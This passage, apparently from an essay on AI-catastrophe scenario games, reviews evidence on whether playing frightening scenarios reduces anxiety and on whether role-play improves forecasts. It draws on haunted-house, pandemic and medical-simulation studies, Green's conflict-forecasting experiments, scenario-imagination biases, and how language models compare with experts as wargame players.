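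The experiments also measured different things. Wang and colleagues used a full questionnaire on state anxiety, while Porter and Goolkasian asked about feeling worried, fearful and anxious. Tsai and colleagues asked how negative a picture made people feel, which could include disgust or pity, and Thompson and colleagues asked how upsetting a video was. A technique that reduces disgust at an injury may not affect dread of the future.

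The experiments provide moderate evidence that reinterpreting an upsetting picture briefly makes it less unpleasant, weaker evidence that a fictional label alone does so, and hardly any evidence that the word "game" reduces fear. A scenario game combines all these influences. It may reassure a player by calling the events fictional while alarming her by putting her in charge of preventing them, and no experiment here indicates which effect would be stronger.

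### An experiment that would test the claim directly

A direct test would need participants who think an AI catastrophe could affect them. Researchers could find them through a survey several weeks earlier that asked about AI among many other subjects. They would include people who say they avoid the topic. They would tell everyone in advance what the session was about, so that anyone who expected to find it unbearable could decline.

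All the sessions would use the same story, perhaps one in which an AI system escapes from a company and two governments blame each other. Researchers would randomly assign groups of six to one of four conditions. Each group would either make the decisions itself or watch a recording of a group that had, and researchers would introduce the session as either a game or a planning exercise. Each watching group would see a recording from a group given the same introduction, so watchers and players would go through the same events and ending.

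Someone other than the facilitator should give the introduction, so that the facilitator doesn't know which version a group has heard. Otherwise the facilitator might act more cheerfully in the sessions introduced as games. A computer could decide chance events from a list fixed in advance, so that every group has the same luck and there are no dice to make the planning exercise look like a game. Another set of people could read an ordinary briefing about the same events, to answer the more practical question of whether games are better than what organizers would otherwise use.

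Participants would fill out the State Anxiety Inventory on arrival, after hearing what they were about to do, when the story ended, the next day and a month later. The second questionnaire would measure anxiety before play, and the last two would distinguish a lasting change from relief at finishing. Participants would also rate how likely and how serious they thought the danger was.

Some people will leave when they learn what the session involves, and fewer may leave if they expect a game. That difference would be a useful result, but it would complicate the comparison because the game groups would keep more of the most fearful people. Researchers should therefore ask those who leave to answer the later questionnaires anyway, and analyze everyone in the condition they were assigned to.

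The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which would be 4 points on the anxiety questionnaire if scores have a standard deviation of 10. At the usual significance threshold, each side of the comparison needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4², or 98 people. But people in the same group affect one another, so six players from one group provide less evidence than six from different groups. If the correlation between members of a group is 0.1, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.5, which raises it to 147 per side, or 294 people in 49 groups of six.

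The same 49 groups can serve for both main comparisons, between a game and a planning exercise and between playing and watching. Testing whether the word "game" affects players more than watchers would take about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. The experiment would be much more practical with a short format like RAND's crisis meetings than with a game as long as Intelligence Rising.

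## Play, frightening entertainment and disaster exercises outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that. In some respects, studies of the pandemic, haunted houses and hospital training come closer to it than the laboratory research, because the fear is often stronger, the danger is sometimes real, and at least one team followed up with participants months later. But few of these studies assigned people at random, so playful adults or horror fans may have differed from everyone else to begin with.

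### Playful people during the pandemic

Shen and Crawley surveyed 503 US adults in the first two weeks of February 2021, when COVID-19 was near a peak and vaccination had just begun. They measured playfulness with a 19-item questionnaire, with statements such as "I can find fun in most situations". They compared the most playful quarter with the least playful quarter, 126 people each, on 19 outcomes.

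The playful group thought the virus was about as much of a threat as the other group did, which suggests that playfulness doesn't work by hiding danger. On a scale of 1 to 6, the playful group rated the general risk of infection at 4.49 and the other group at 4.50. They rated their own risk at 3.10 and 3.22 respectively, and both groups reported taking precautions to about the same degree. With samples of this size, the true difference in perceived general risk is unlikely to be more than about a third of a point.

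The groups differed most in how they said they coped. On a scale of resilient coping, the playful group averaged 4.09 out of 5 and the other group 3.38, a gap of about one standard deviation (calculated from the published figures). Playful people were also more optimistic that vaccines would help and that life would return to normal, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations, and this difference fell just short of statistical significance when Shen and Crawley used two other ways of dividing the sample.

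These results give less support to the claim that play makes a frightening subject easier to think about. When asked whether "thinking about being infected with COVID-19 stresses me out", the playful group averaged 3.87 and the other group 3.92. Playful people seem to have found the thought just as stressful, although they reported doing more about their situation. This is a single question, but few studies have included one so close to the claim.

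The difference in coping may also be partly a result of the study's methods. People score higher on the coping scale if they say they look for creative ways to alter difficult situations, and anyone who thinks of herself as inventive and fun would probably agree with that as well as with the playfulness items. Comparing the most and least playful quarters also makes the difference larger than it would be between people nearer the middle.

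Playful adults also reported more support from family and friends, and Shen and Crawley suspect that they actually have larger social networks. That support could explain some of the coping, which is another reason not to infer a game's effect from a personality trait. The trait is more useful as something for organizers to measure, because a game that works well for playful volunteers may not work for a department that has to attend.

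In interviews for *Playfulness causes meaningful wellbeing* (Masek, 2026), 82 young adults from 42 countries, all at a Finnish university, described 125 highly playful experiences and what these had meant to them. Stress reduction was one of the four main benefits they named. But they chose their most playful memories, which were probably happy ones, and Masek did not compare these with other kinds of experience. The interviews therefore show only that participants believed play had benefited them, which is a weaker claim than the title makes.

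### People who pay to be frightened

Some people seek out fear for enjoyment, which researchers call recreational fear. *Playing With Fear* (Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues, 2020) studied it at a haunted house in Denmark where, according to The Psychologist, actors playing spooky characters confront visitors as they walk through the rooms. The researchers fitted 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 with heart-rate monitors, filmed them at the scariest points and asked them about the experience.

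*Playing With Fear* reports that visitors enjoyed the haunted house most when it frightened them moderately, and less when it frightened them too little or too much. More frightened visitors had larger swings in heart rate, while enjoyment was highest among those whose heart rates showed a moderate amount of small fluctuation.

This gives designers a reason not to minimize fear, because players who feel none may lose interest. But the best level of fear varies from person to person, and everyone at the table hears the same announcements, such as that the missiles have landed. The study also measured only visitors' enjoyment, not whether they were less afraid of anything afterwards.

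Who people are with also affects how they respond to frightening entertainment. *Pandora's Box* (2022), a column of research news, describes an experiment by Tashjian and colleagues in which 156 people, in small groups, spent half an hour in a 17-room haunted house. They faced threats such as a speeding car and a firing squad while wristbands measured how much they sweated. People with friends were more physically aroused than people with strangers. Friends may still make the experience more welcome. Aarhus University's *Recreational Fear 101* mentions a study in which 32 percent of people liked horror only in certain contexts, such as with friends they trusted. Colleagues playing a scenario game together might likewise react more strongly than strangers would and be more willing to take part.

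Tashjian and colleagues also found that people who reacted strongly to the first room reacted increasingly strongly as they continued. This is weak evidence against the hope that fear will fade within one session. However, each room contained a new threat, while exposure therapy normally repeats the same one.

Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of excitement and enjoyment*, asked 558 people to rate ten clips from horror films, each 20 to 30 seconds long. People who found the clips more frightening and more real also tended to enjoy them more, whereas the idea that fiction protects people would suggest that they enjoy horror more when it seems less real. People who were anxious in general enjoyed the clips no less than others did. Some of this may just reflect how people use rating scales, because someone who gives high marks for fear may give high marks for everything. Also, a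 horror clip can seem real without posing any real danger to the viewer.

Studies like these may also miss people who avoid frightening material. Kiss and colleagues recruited through film groups on social media and email lists, and about 81 percent of their participants already watched horror. They excluded another 35 people who did not agree to watch the clips. Those 35 may have been the most like an official who avoids reading about AI catastrophes.

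The best-known evidence that frightening fiction prepares people for real trouble is a finding by Scrivner and colleagues, reported in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a paper on horror films. People who had seen more horror films said they were more psychologically resilient in the early months of COVID-19. These viewers may have benefited from practice at being afraid, which would support the use of scenario games, or people who handle fear well may be more likely to watch horror. Martin (2019), in the research review *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, concludes that less fearful and less empathetic people tend to enjoy horror more. It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the resilience result, and repeating the survey would not show which explanation is right. That would require assigning some people to watch horror films and others not to, some time before a stressful event.

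*Surfing uncertainty with screams* adds that *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, became one of the ten most rented films in 2020. So a real danger does not always drive people away from stories about it, though the ranking does not show whether the people who rented the film were afraid of the real virus.

### A trial in which the patient dies

Many medical instructors avoid letting a simulated patient die because they fear it will upset trainees or seem like a punishment. Philippon, Bokobza and colleagues (2016) note in *Effect of simulated patient death on emergency worker's anxiety* that this caution rests on expert opinion, and they tested it at emergency departments in Paris. Their trial is probably the best available evidence on whether rehearsing the worst outcome leaves people more anxious.

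They randomly assigned 25 teams, each with a junior doctor, two nurses, a healthcare assistant and sometimes a fifth member, to one of two versions of the same exercise. A 35-year-old man, played by a manikin, had a cardiac arrest caused by an inherited heart condition. In one version, his heart started again after three electric shocks. In the other, it stopped altogether, and an instructor playing an intensive care doctor took the patient away. Right after the session, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes, the instructors told the team that he had died after another 45 minutes of attempts to revive him. Everyone then had a debrief of about half an hour, in which the instructors encouraged them to talk about the death.

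The nurses and assistants had to take a simulation course anyway, and only three people refused to join the study, so the participants were much less self-selected than a sample of horror fans. Philippon and colleagues analyzed data from 120 people, using the State Anxiety Inventory to measure how anxious they felt when caring for a patient whose life was in danger.

| Average anxiety | Patient died | Patient survived |
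|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| One month later | 40.2 | 38.3 |
| Three months later | 37.1 | 39.1 |

After a month, anxiety had fallen by 6.6 points in the teams whose patient died and by 6.0 in the teams whose patient survived. The difference was 0.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.4 points in favor of the teams whose patient survived to 3.4 in favor of the others. This ruled out a disadvantage of 3 points, the limit the researchers had set, so they could conclude that the death was not meaningfully worse. After three months, anxiety had fallen by 9.5 points in the teams whose patient died and by 5.6 in the others, a difference of 4.0 points (0.1 to 7.9).

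The result at one month is fairly convincing, but the apparent benefit at three months is much less so. The teams whose patient died started out more anxious, so their anxiety had more room to fall, and the two groups' scores at three months did not differ significantly. The researchers also appear to have used an ordinary t-test, which treats teammates as independent. When planning the study, they assumed a correlation between teammates of only 0.01. If it was really 0.1, the interval at one month would run from about −2.9 to 3.9, still just within the limit, but the interval at three months would run from about −0.5 to 8.5, which includes zero.

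The trial also doesn't show that the exercise made anyone calmer. Both groups took part in one, so nobody knows how far anxiety would have fallen without it. Some participants may have gained confidence by treating real emergencies in the meantime.

Philippon and colleagues did not measure how people felt immediately after the simulated death, but they cite an earlier randomized study by Fraser and colleagues that found more negative emotions right after a manikin died. Together, the studies suggest that people feel bad at first but are no more anxious a month later. Both the idea of play as a separate world and the idea of exposure would predict this. The two groups were also equally willing to take another course, although the main concern under the exposure theory is that frightened people will stay away.

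It is uncertain how much of this carries over to an AI catastrophe. A nurse has good reason to become less anxious with practice, because she will see cardiac arrests again and will be better at treating them. Someone who plays a prime minister has less reason, because she may never face the crisis and may have learned nothing that would stop it. The Paris trial also simulated the death of one fictional stranger, and most participants had dealt with a cardiac arrest before. The trial is more relevant to officials in exercises like RAND's crisis meetings, who might have to respond to a real crisis, than to the general public. At least for those officials, it gives organizers some reason not to force a happy ending.

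### Satisfied, confident and possibly still afraid

Most research on disaster exercises does not measure anxiety. In *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a contest for 90 nurses from 30 Chinese healthcare institutions. Teams worked through an earthquake, a traffic accident and an outbreak of an unknown respiratory disease, spending 90 minutes on each, while expert judges scored their decisions. Afterwards, 85 of the nurses rated their satisfaction with the teaching at an average of 4.46 out of 5 and their confidence in their learning at 4.40.

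The nurses also rated their own knowledge higher than they had a week earlier. For triage (deciding whom to treat first), the median rating rose from 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5. At least one nurse had studied hard for the contest, and there was no comparison group that skipped it, so some of the gain may have come from reading. The researchers also credit the contest with disaster-related activities at the nurses' institutions in 2025, such as drills and public education. But they counted activities for the whole year, and the ethics committee approved the study only at the end of July, so some may have taken place before the contest.

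Hu and colleagues suggest that tabletop exercises may be less stressful than full-scale ones, but they didn't measure stress. The only hint is that one nurse described the atmosphere as "quite tense" in an interview. Nurses can be pleased with an exercise and confident about triage and still dread an earthquake. They might even dread it more after learning how many patients they would have to turn away.

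Adding game elements does not necessarily make an exercise more enjoyable. In *Tutorless board game as an alternative to tabletop exercise* (Chew, Wong and colleagues, 2023), 113 final-year medical students in Malaysia tried both a board game and a tabletop exercise. In the board game, four players worked together to sort accident victims and move them to hospital wards before time ran out. The students' ratings of how well each format promoted fun did not differ significantly. They rated the tabletop exercise as more useful and easier to use, and were more motivated to keep learning that way.

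Both formats received the highest possible median score for fun, so the scale could hardly have shown a difference. The tabletop exercise also had a tutor throughout, while the board game had one only for the introduction and debrief, and a good tutor may matter more than the format. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons of an exercise with a more game-like version, and the game-like version did not do better on any measure. This suggests that people planning AI exercises may gain more from a good facilitator than from adding cards and dice.

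*Effectiveness of Gamified Teaching in Disaster Nursing Education for Health Care Workers* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 studies with a total of 1,660 nurses and nursing students. Most measured knowledge or practical skill, nine measured satisfaction and two measured self-efficacy. The review does not list anxiety among the outcomes. Only one study was a randomized trial, in which a themed game improved students' disaster nursing more than an ordinary scenario simulation did. Six had no comparison group. The review reasonably supports the claim that such games can teach people procedures, at least for a while, though only four studies checked whether the knowledge lasted.

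### A climate game that left people alarmed but hopeful

World Climate is closer to the AI games in subject, because its players confront a future that could be disastrous for everyone. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018. For *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed 2,042 participants in 39 sessions before and after play.

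Players form six delegations to the United Nations climate talks, and the facilitator plays a senior UN official who briefs them on the science. After negotiating, each delegation announces how far it will cut emissions and what it will do about forests. The facilitator enters these pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS, which calculates the resulting warming in about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first round always fails, often leaving the world about 3.3°C warmer by 2100. The facilitator shows what this would mean, for example with maps of flooded coastal cities, and the delegations negotiate again.

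After the game, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more eager to learn and more inclined to act. People whose sense of urgency grew more tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to greater willingness. Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets gained as much as those who supported it.

The combination of urgency and hope is the most interesting result for AI games. It suggests that players can stay engaged without becoming calm, and that a game can make a danger feel more pressing without making people despair. Two students had not relaxed but still sounded willing to engage with the subject. A high school student in Miami reported feeling "Alarmed but hopeful," and an undergraduate wrote, "I was surprised how angry I became."

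The order of play may help explain the hope. Players see their first plan fail, then try another, and a model shows them whether it does better. Research on fear appeals recommends something similar, giving frightened people evidence that a response works. Neither Intelligence Rising nor RAND's crisis meetings give players this kind of second chance.

An AI game could easily copy the second chance, but copying the C-ROADS model would be much harder. C-ROADS closely reproduces past climate data, and players can change its assumptions to see how much they matter. Nobody has a comparable model of whether a treaty or a year of safety research would prevent a loss of control over AI.

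The World Climate study also has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after survey. No group heard the same briefing without playing, so the briefing or the computer model might account for the gains, and the role-play might add little. Participants could probably tell which answers the organizers wanted. The survey also measured intentions, and in the research on fear appeals, intentions changed about twice as much as behavior did.

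### Distress that lasts, and the debrief

Few of these studies looked for harm. The clearest sign that fiction can have unpleasant after-effects comes from horror films. Martin describes an analysis of 530 papers by students about their experiences with these films. About 46 percent reported trouble sleeping afterwards and 75 percent reported anxiety. Some became afraid to swim in lakes or the sea, and others avoided camping or felt uneasy around clowns.

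These figures show that fear can outlast a story even when the viewer knows it is invented. They don't show how often films have such effects, because students asked to write about horror films will naturally pick the ones that frightened them most. Players who are uneasy after a game about AI may find its subject harder to avoid than viewers of *Jaws*, who can stay out of the water, because the players may have to use an AI system at work the next morning.

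It is hard to predict who will react badly. Philippon and colleagues acknowledge that people who were already very anxious might respond differently to a simulated death, but their trial was too small to test this. Tashjian's haunted house study suggests that a strong early reaction can be a warning, so a facilitator might check on a player who seems shaken after the first round and make it easy for them to leave.

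Warning people beforehand may increase their fear. Martin cites a study in which telling adults about the kinds of events they were about to see in horror films made the films more frightening and upsetting. In another, with 121 people at a US cinema, those who said they had previously been afraid of the sort of thing the warning described were more frightened by the film. For children, by contrast, information about what they feared tended to reduce the fear. Organizers still owe players a warning, since people can't decline what they don't know about. It would probably help most in the invitation, because refusing is easier then than when everyone is already sitting at the table.

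The usual remedy for distress is a debrief, but there is little evidence on whether it works. In the Paris trial, the debrief lasted at least twice as long as the exercise. Both groups had one, so the trial cannot show whether the debrief was the main reason the death did no lasting harm or made no difference. The nurses' contest and the medical students' board game also ended with debriefs, but neither study compared them with anything else.

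A debrief about AI would also differ from one after a medical simulation. An instructor in Paris could tell the team what it had done well and that some patients die whatever anyone does. The facilitator of an AI game may believe that the danger is real and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, so answering a frightened player's questions honestly could make the player feel worse.

The best time for the debrief is also uncertain. The Paris instructors held it immediately, while Bloomfield advised waiting until players' feelings had faded. Researchers could test this without denying anyone a debrief by randomly assigning groups to have it right after play or the next day, then measuring anxiety a month later. For now, an organizer who relies on the Paris result to justify a catastrophic ending should probably allow as much time for discussion as the Paris instructors did.

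## Experiments on whether playing out a future improves forecasts

A game can change how players feel about the future without giving them an accurate idea of what will happen. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested whether playing improves forecasts by scoring role-players and non-players against the same known outcomes.

Green (2002) opens *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* with an example from the electricity industry. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state generator, and executives at a private competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how the new companies would trade. The result was so far from what they expected that they ignored it. One manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost." As with Bloomfield's successes, there is no count of how many similar exercises gave wrong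 forecasts.

### Role-players against game theorists

Green took six real disputes, disguised most of them, and asked three kinds of people which decision on a list the parties had made.

In one dispute, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller raise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. The role-players, mostly university students, worked in groups of two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player read about their own role before reading about the dispute, and wore a badge with the character's name. The two sides then negotiated, and if they had no deal after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, the players marked the option that matched their group's decision or, if they had run out of time, the one they thought the group would have reached. Green counted this as the group's forecast, and 18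 of the 22 groups got it right.

Other students read the same material and judged for themselves what had happened. The third group of forecasters were game theorists, who use mathematics to study how decision makers respond to one another. Green wrote to 558 of them and received predictions from 21.

On average across the six disputes, the role-playing groups were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent, and the students who only read the material 28 percent. Random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time.

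Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three disputes and dropped one, about a drug company's board. He had a good reason to drop it, since nobody represented the drug's consumers and the board had no opponent to react to. But he did so after seeing the results, and it was the only one of the six in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84 percent to 76. These are the results for the remaining eight:

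| Dispute | Random choice | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steelmaker's investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
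| Employee's grievance about her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players did best in all eight disputes. If they and the game theorists had been equally good, the role-players would have won all eight only about once in 256 tries. This calculation counts disputes rather than the 105 group forecasts, because results from 22 groups playing the same nurses' strike are mostly evidence about that strike.

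Pooling the groups helped a great deal. The role-players' most common decision was the right one in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, in which hardly anyone predicted that the government would give in.

These results would have surprised most people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for role-playing novices and 30 percent for novices using their own judgment.

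### The critics' replies

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several comments alongside the first study. As Green reports, Erev and colleagues and Goodwin suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others, so he chose the three new disputes to resemble ones that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists did better on these, at 39 percent, but the role-players reached 63 percent.

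*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary on a student's blog, describes two other replies. Bolton objected to the way Green had tested game theory and argued that a designer needs some game theory to set up a role-play. That may be true, but it wouldn't make game theorists good forecasters. Wright asked why untrained students should do so well. He suggested that people have relevant experience of conflict in their own lives but recognize its relevance only once they are caught up in a role.

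Armstrong (2002) defended the study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. He pointed out that the game theorists had volunteered, while many of the students were a captive audience in class, which should have favored the game theorists. He was not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues had collected much of the data on four of the six disputes. The experimenters also expected role-play to win. Armstrong doubted that this expectation had influenced anyone, but he still wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. It is unclear whether anyone has.

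A more serious weakness seems to be that each role-play forecast came from several people who had talked, sometimes for an hour or more, while the students using their own judgment worked alone or in pairs. Some of the advantage may therefore come from discussion rather than from playing roles. A fairer comparison would have other groups discuss the dispute as themselves, with the same material and the same amount of time.

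A later experiment answers part of this objection. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked forecasters to imagine themselves as each party without acting anything out. Across nine disputes, 27 students at a naval postgraduate school were right 31 percent of the time, and 103 second-year university students were right 33 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 28 percent, and groups that acted out the same disputes reached 60 percent.

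Thinking about the roles alone adds almost nothing to forecast accuracy, so a memo on "how Beijing sees it" is probably a poor substitute for a game. The result suggests that games are informative because the players interact, perhaps because a player who means to compromise finds the other side's offer insulting. It does not show that the roles themselves matter, because the comparison with a group discussion is still missing.

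### Why forecasting AI is harder than forecasting a strike

Green's participants chose from lists that contained the right answer, or something close to it. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers compiled the list after the dispute had ended. Green acknowledges this and calls for tests on unresolved conflicts. Nobody can compile a list of outcomes for the next twenty years of AI that is sure to include the right one, so a forecaster who divides all the probability among five imagined outcomes may leave out the one that happens.

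The outcomes of the disputes also depended almost entirely on what a few people would accept, so students playing nurses and managers can reproduce most of what decides a pay dispute. But students playing heads of government cannot find out by negotiating whether a safety technique works or how soon an AI system will be able to do research. In the AI games, the designers or the dice supply these facts, so the players' skill at simulating one another does not make the facts more accurate.

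A strike also ends in one decision, whereas a game about AI involves dozens, and a wrong choice early on changes the situation players face in all the later ones. Even if groups were right 62 percent of the time at each step, few would follow the real course of events for long.

Other methods are also somewhat weaker for forecasting catastrophic AI futures. Green's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts who systematically compared a dispute with similar past ones were right 45 percent of the time. This is more accurate than unaided judgment and cheaper than assembling players for a game. The method relies on past cases, though, and forecasters have hundreds of strikes to compare but no AI takeovers.

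The experiments best support using role-play for small questions about what people will do, such as whether a company whose AI system escapes will tell its government on the first day. That decision depends on a few people with fairly clear interests and few options. Organizers could have twenty groups play the meeting where it is made. To check whether the method works in this field, they could do the same with current disputes between AI companies and regulators, writing down the options and forecasts before each dispute ends.

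A forecast can be useful even when it favors the wrong outcome. Armstrong describes a study of a negotiation over journal royalties between a publisher and a forecasting institute. The talks ended in cancellation of the contract. Role-plays had put the chance of this at 42 percent, and unaided judges had put it at 12 percent. The role-plays still pointed to an agreement as the likelier result, but a 42 percent chance would have been reason enough to prepare for cancellation.

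### Imagining an ending makes it seem likelier

Green recorded what his role-players did instead of asking them how likely they thought a decision was. This matters because there is good reason to distrust people's beliefs about a future they have spent hours picturing.

John Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll found a similar pattern when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Nobody had learned anything new about the candidates or the team. The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it once makes it easier to imagine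 again.

Later experiments extended the result to events in people's own lives and found an exception. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine having an invented illness. Imagining symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, made the illness seem more likely, but the effort of imagining hard-to-picture symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, made it seem less likely.

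This suggests that in games about AI, the bias will vary with the danger. Most people can picture missiles landing much more easily than they can picture people gradually losing influence to software over ten years, and players who try and fail to picture that loss may conclude that it won't happen. A game could leave its players too worried about the catastrophes that are easy to picture and not worried enough about the rest.

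A rise in someone's estimate after the exercise doesn't show that they learned anything, because the exercise would also raise an estimate that was already too high. The new estimate may still be more accurate, since someone who had never considered an AI catastrophe may have started far too low.

### Why detailed stories persuade

Scenario designers add detail to make a story believable, but each added detail makes the story less probable, because everything in it has to happen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a more detailed story to be more probable. In one study, some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland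 *and* relations would break. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although the two events together can't be more probable than the break in relations alone.

The invasion gave a reason for the break. In a game, the facilitator likewise gives a reason for each turn's events, using what happened in the turn before.

Suppose that a game tells the following story. A company builds an AI system that can do AI research. A rival state steals it. The two governments fail to agree on a pause. One of them deploys a successor without enough testing, and the successor escapes. Suppose also that each step has a probability of 0.7, given that the earlier ones have happened. Each step is then more likely than not, and the story as a whole may feel about 70 percent likely. Its real probability is

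0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168,

or about 17 percent. The story is already slightly less likely than not after the second step, at 49 percent. For the whole to reach 70 percent, each step would need a probability of about 93 percent.

Players find this hard to grasp intuitively because each step in the game either happens or doesn't. Once the facilitator announces that the theft has succeeded, everyone treats it as fact and stops accounting for the 30 percent chance that it would have failed.

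The calculation can also mislead in the other direction. Each 0.7 must be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the 0.7s are instead separate estimates for events with a common cause, such as reckless governments, the steps may tend to happen together, and the true figure could be much higher than 17 percent. The 17 percent also covers only this story, and a system might escape without any theft. A skeptic who splits one route to disaster into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities therefore has not shown that disaster is unlikely.

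Exploring several stories instead of one can also distort forecasts. Philip Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having experts work through different possible futures, including some for Canada and the possible secession of Quebec. The experts raised their probabilities for many of the futures they explored without lowering the others to match. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to more than one, which cannot be right because only one of those futures can come true. The open-minded experts who usually forecast best were the most susceptible, probably because they were the most willing to take each story seriously.

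In a hypothetical example, an official first gives an AI race a 30 percent chance of ending in a treaty, 20 percent in war and 50 percent in neither. After spending an afternoon playing out each ending, she raises her estimates to 45, 35 and 60 percent, which total 140. Scaling them to total 100 gives 32, 25 and 43, close to her original estimates. Most of the change was a general increase in all three estimates, though the exercise seemed to teach her something about each ending.

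The problem is worse when a group plays only one catastrophe, because nobody asks about the other endings and so the probabilities can't be added up to reveal the error. Organizers who want forecasts from players should therefore ask for the probability of every ending, before and after play, and require the probabilities to total 100 percent.

### What zero delays in 43 games can show

An analyst can avoid much of this by treating what players do as data and setting aside what they come to believe. The data still need careful handling, including the most striking result from Intelligence Rising, that no team delayed deployment at the end because of safety concerns.

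Suppose that each game has the same probability *p* of producing such a delay, and that the games are independent. The chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is (1 − *p*)⁴³. If *p* were 20 percent, that chance would be less than one in ten thousand, so 20 percent is hard to believe. To find the highest rate that the data do not rule out at the usual 95 percent level, set the chance equal to 0.05:

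(1 − *p*)⁴³ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.067.

The statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/*n* when the event has not happened in *n* trials. Here the limit is 3/43, or about 7 percent, so although the observed rate is zero, the data are compatible with a delay in about one game out of 15.

Even this limit is probably too low, because the 43 games had only three facilitators and so are not fully independent. If they carry as much information as 20 independent games, the limit rises to about 14 percent. Counting only the 17 games for which facilitators filled out a form would raise it to 16 percent.

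More importantly, the 7 percent limit applies to further games with similar players, incentives and facilitators, not to the chance that a real company would wait. Running 4,300 games could reduce random error and lower the limit to 0.07 percent. That would give a very precise estimate of how people behave when a safe deployment wins and the session ends in ten minutes. But the extra games would add no evidence about how a chief executive would act when their family will live with the result, because the game would be no closer to the real decision.

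### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers who use experimental wargames deal with this difficulty by studying a narrower question. They run the same game with many groups, change one condition for some of them, and compare the results. The players may be too bold or the facilitator too gloomy, but if this is equally true in both sets of groups, it cannot explain a difference between their results.

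In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used this approach with 580 players in a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team could hack its enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams with vulnerable systems did not rush to fire their weapons before losing them to a hack, though many strategists had feared they would. Teams that were confident in their own hacking were the greater danger, because they attacked the enemy's forces more aggressively.

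A single game could not have produced this finding, because a facilitator who saw one vulnerable team hold back would not have known whether an invulnerable team would have done the same. The experiment indicates the direction of one factor's effect, at least among people like the players, which is often what a planner needs to know. It does not show how often real crises turn nuclear.

One such experiment would remove the victory conditions from 20 of 40 games of Intelligence Rising. If no group delays under the present rules, at least five of the 20 groups playing without victory conditions would have to delay for the difference to be statistically significant (two-sided Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.047). The 40 games would take 160 hours at four hours each, somewhat less than the team has already spent on 43 games that it cannot compare in this way.

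Organizers would have to give up some freedom to improvise. A facilitator who invents a new crisis whenever play slows down makes the game more enjoyable, but also introduces unplanned differences between games.

### Language models as players

Human players are the main expense in running a game. With language models playing every role, a researcher can run a thousand games overnight, which could eliminate the shortage of data.

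Language models do not play quite as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Experts and models agreed considerably on the broad response but differed significantly in the actions they chose, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model acted out the discussion among a team's members, the simulated members agreed far too readily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. This is a serious failing in a substitute for human role-players, whose value in Green's experiments seems to come from conflict between people who want different things.

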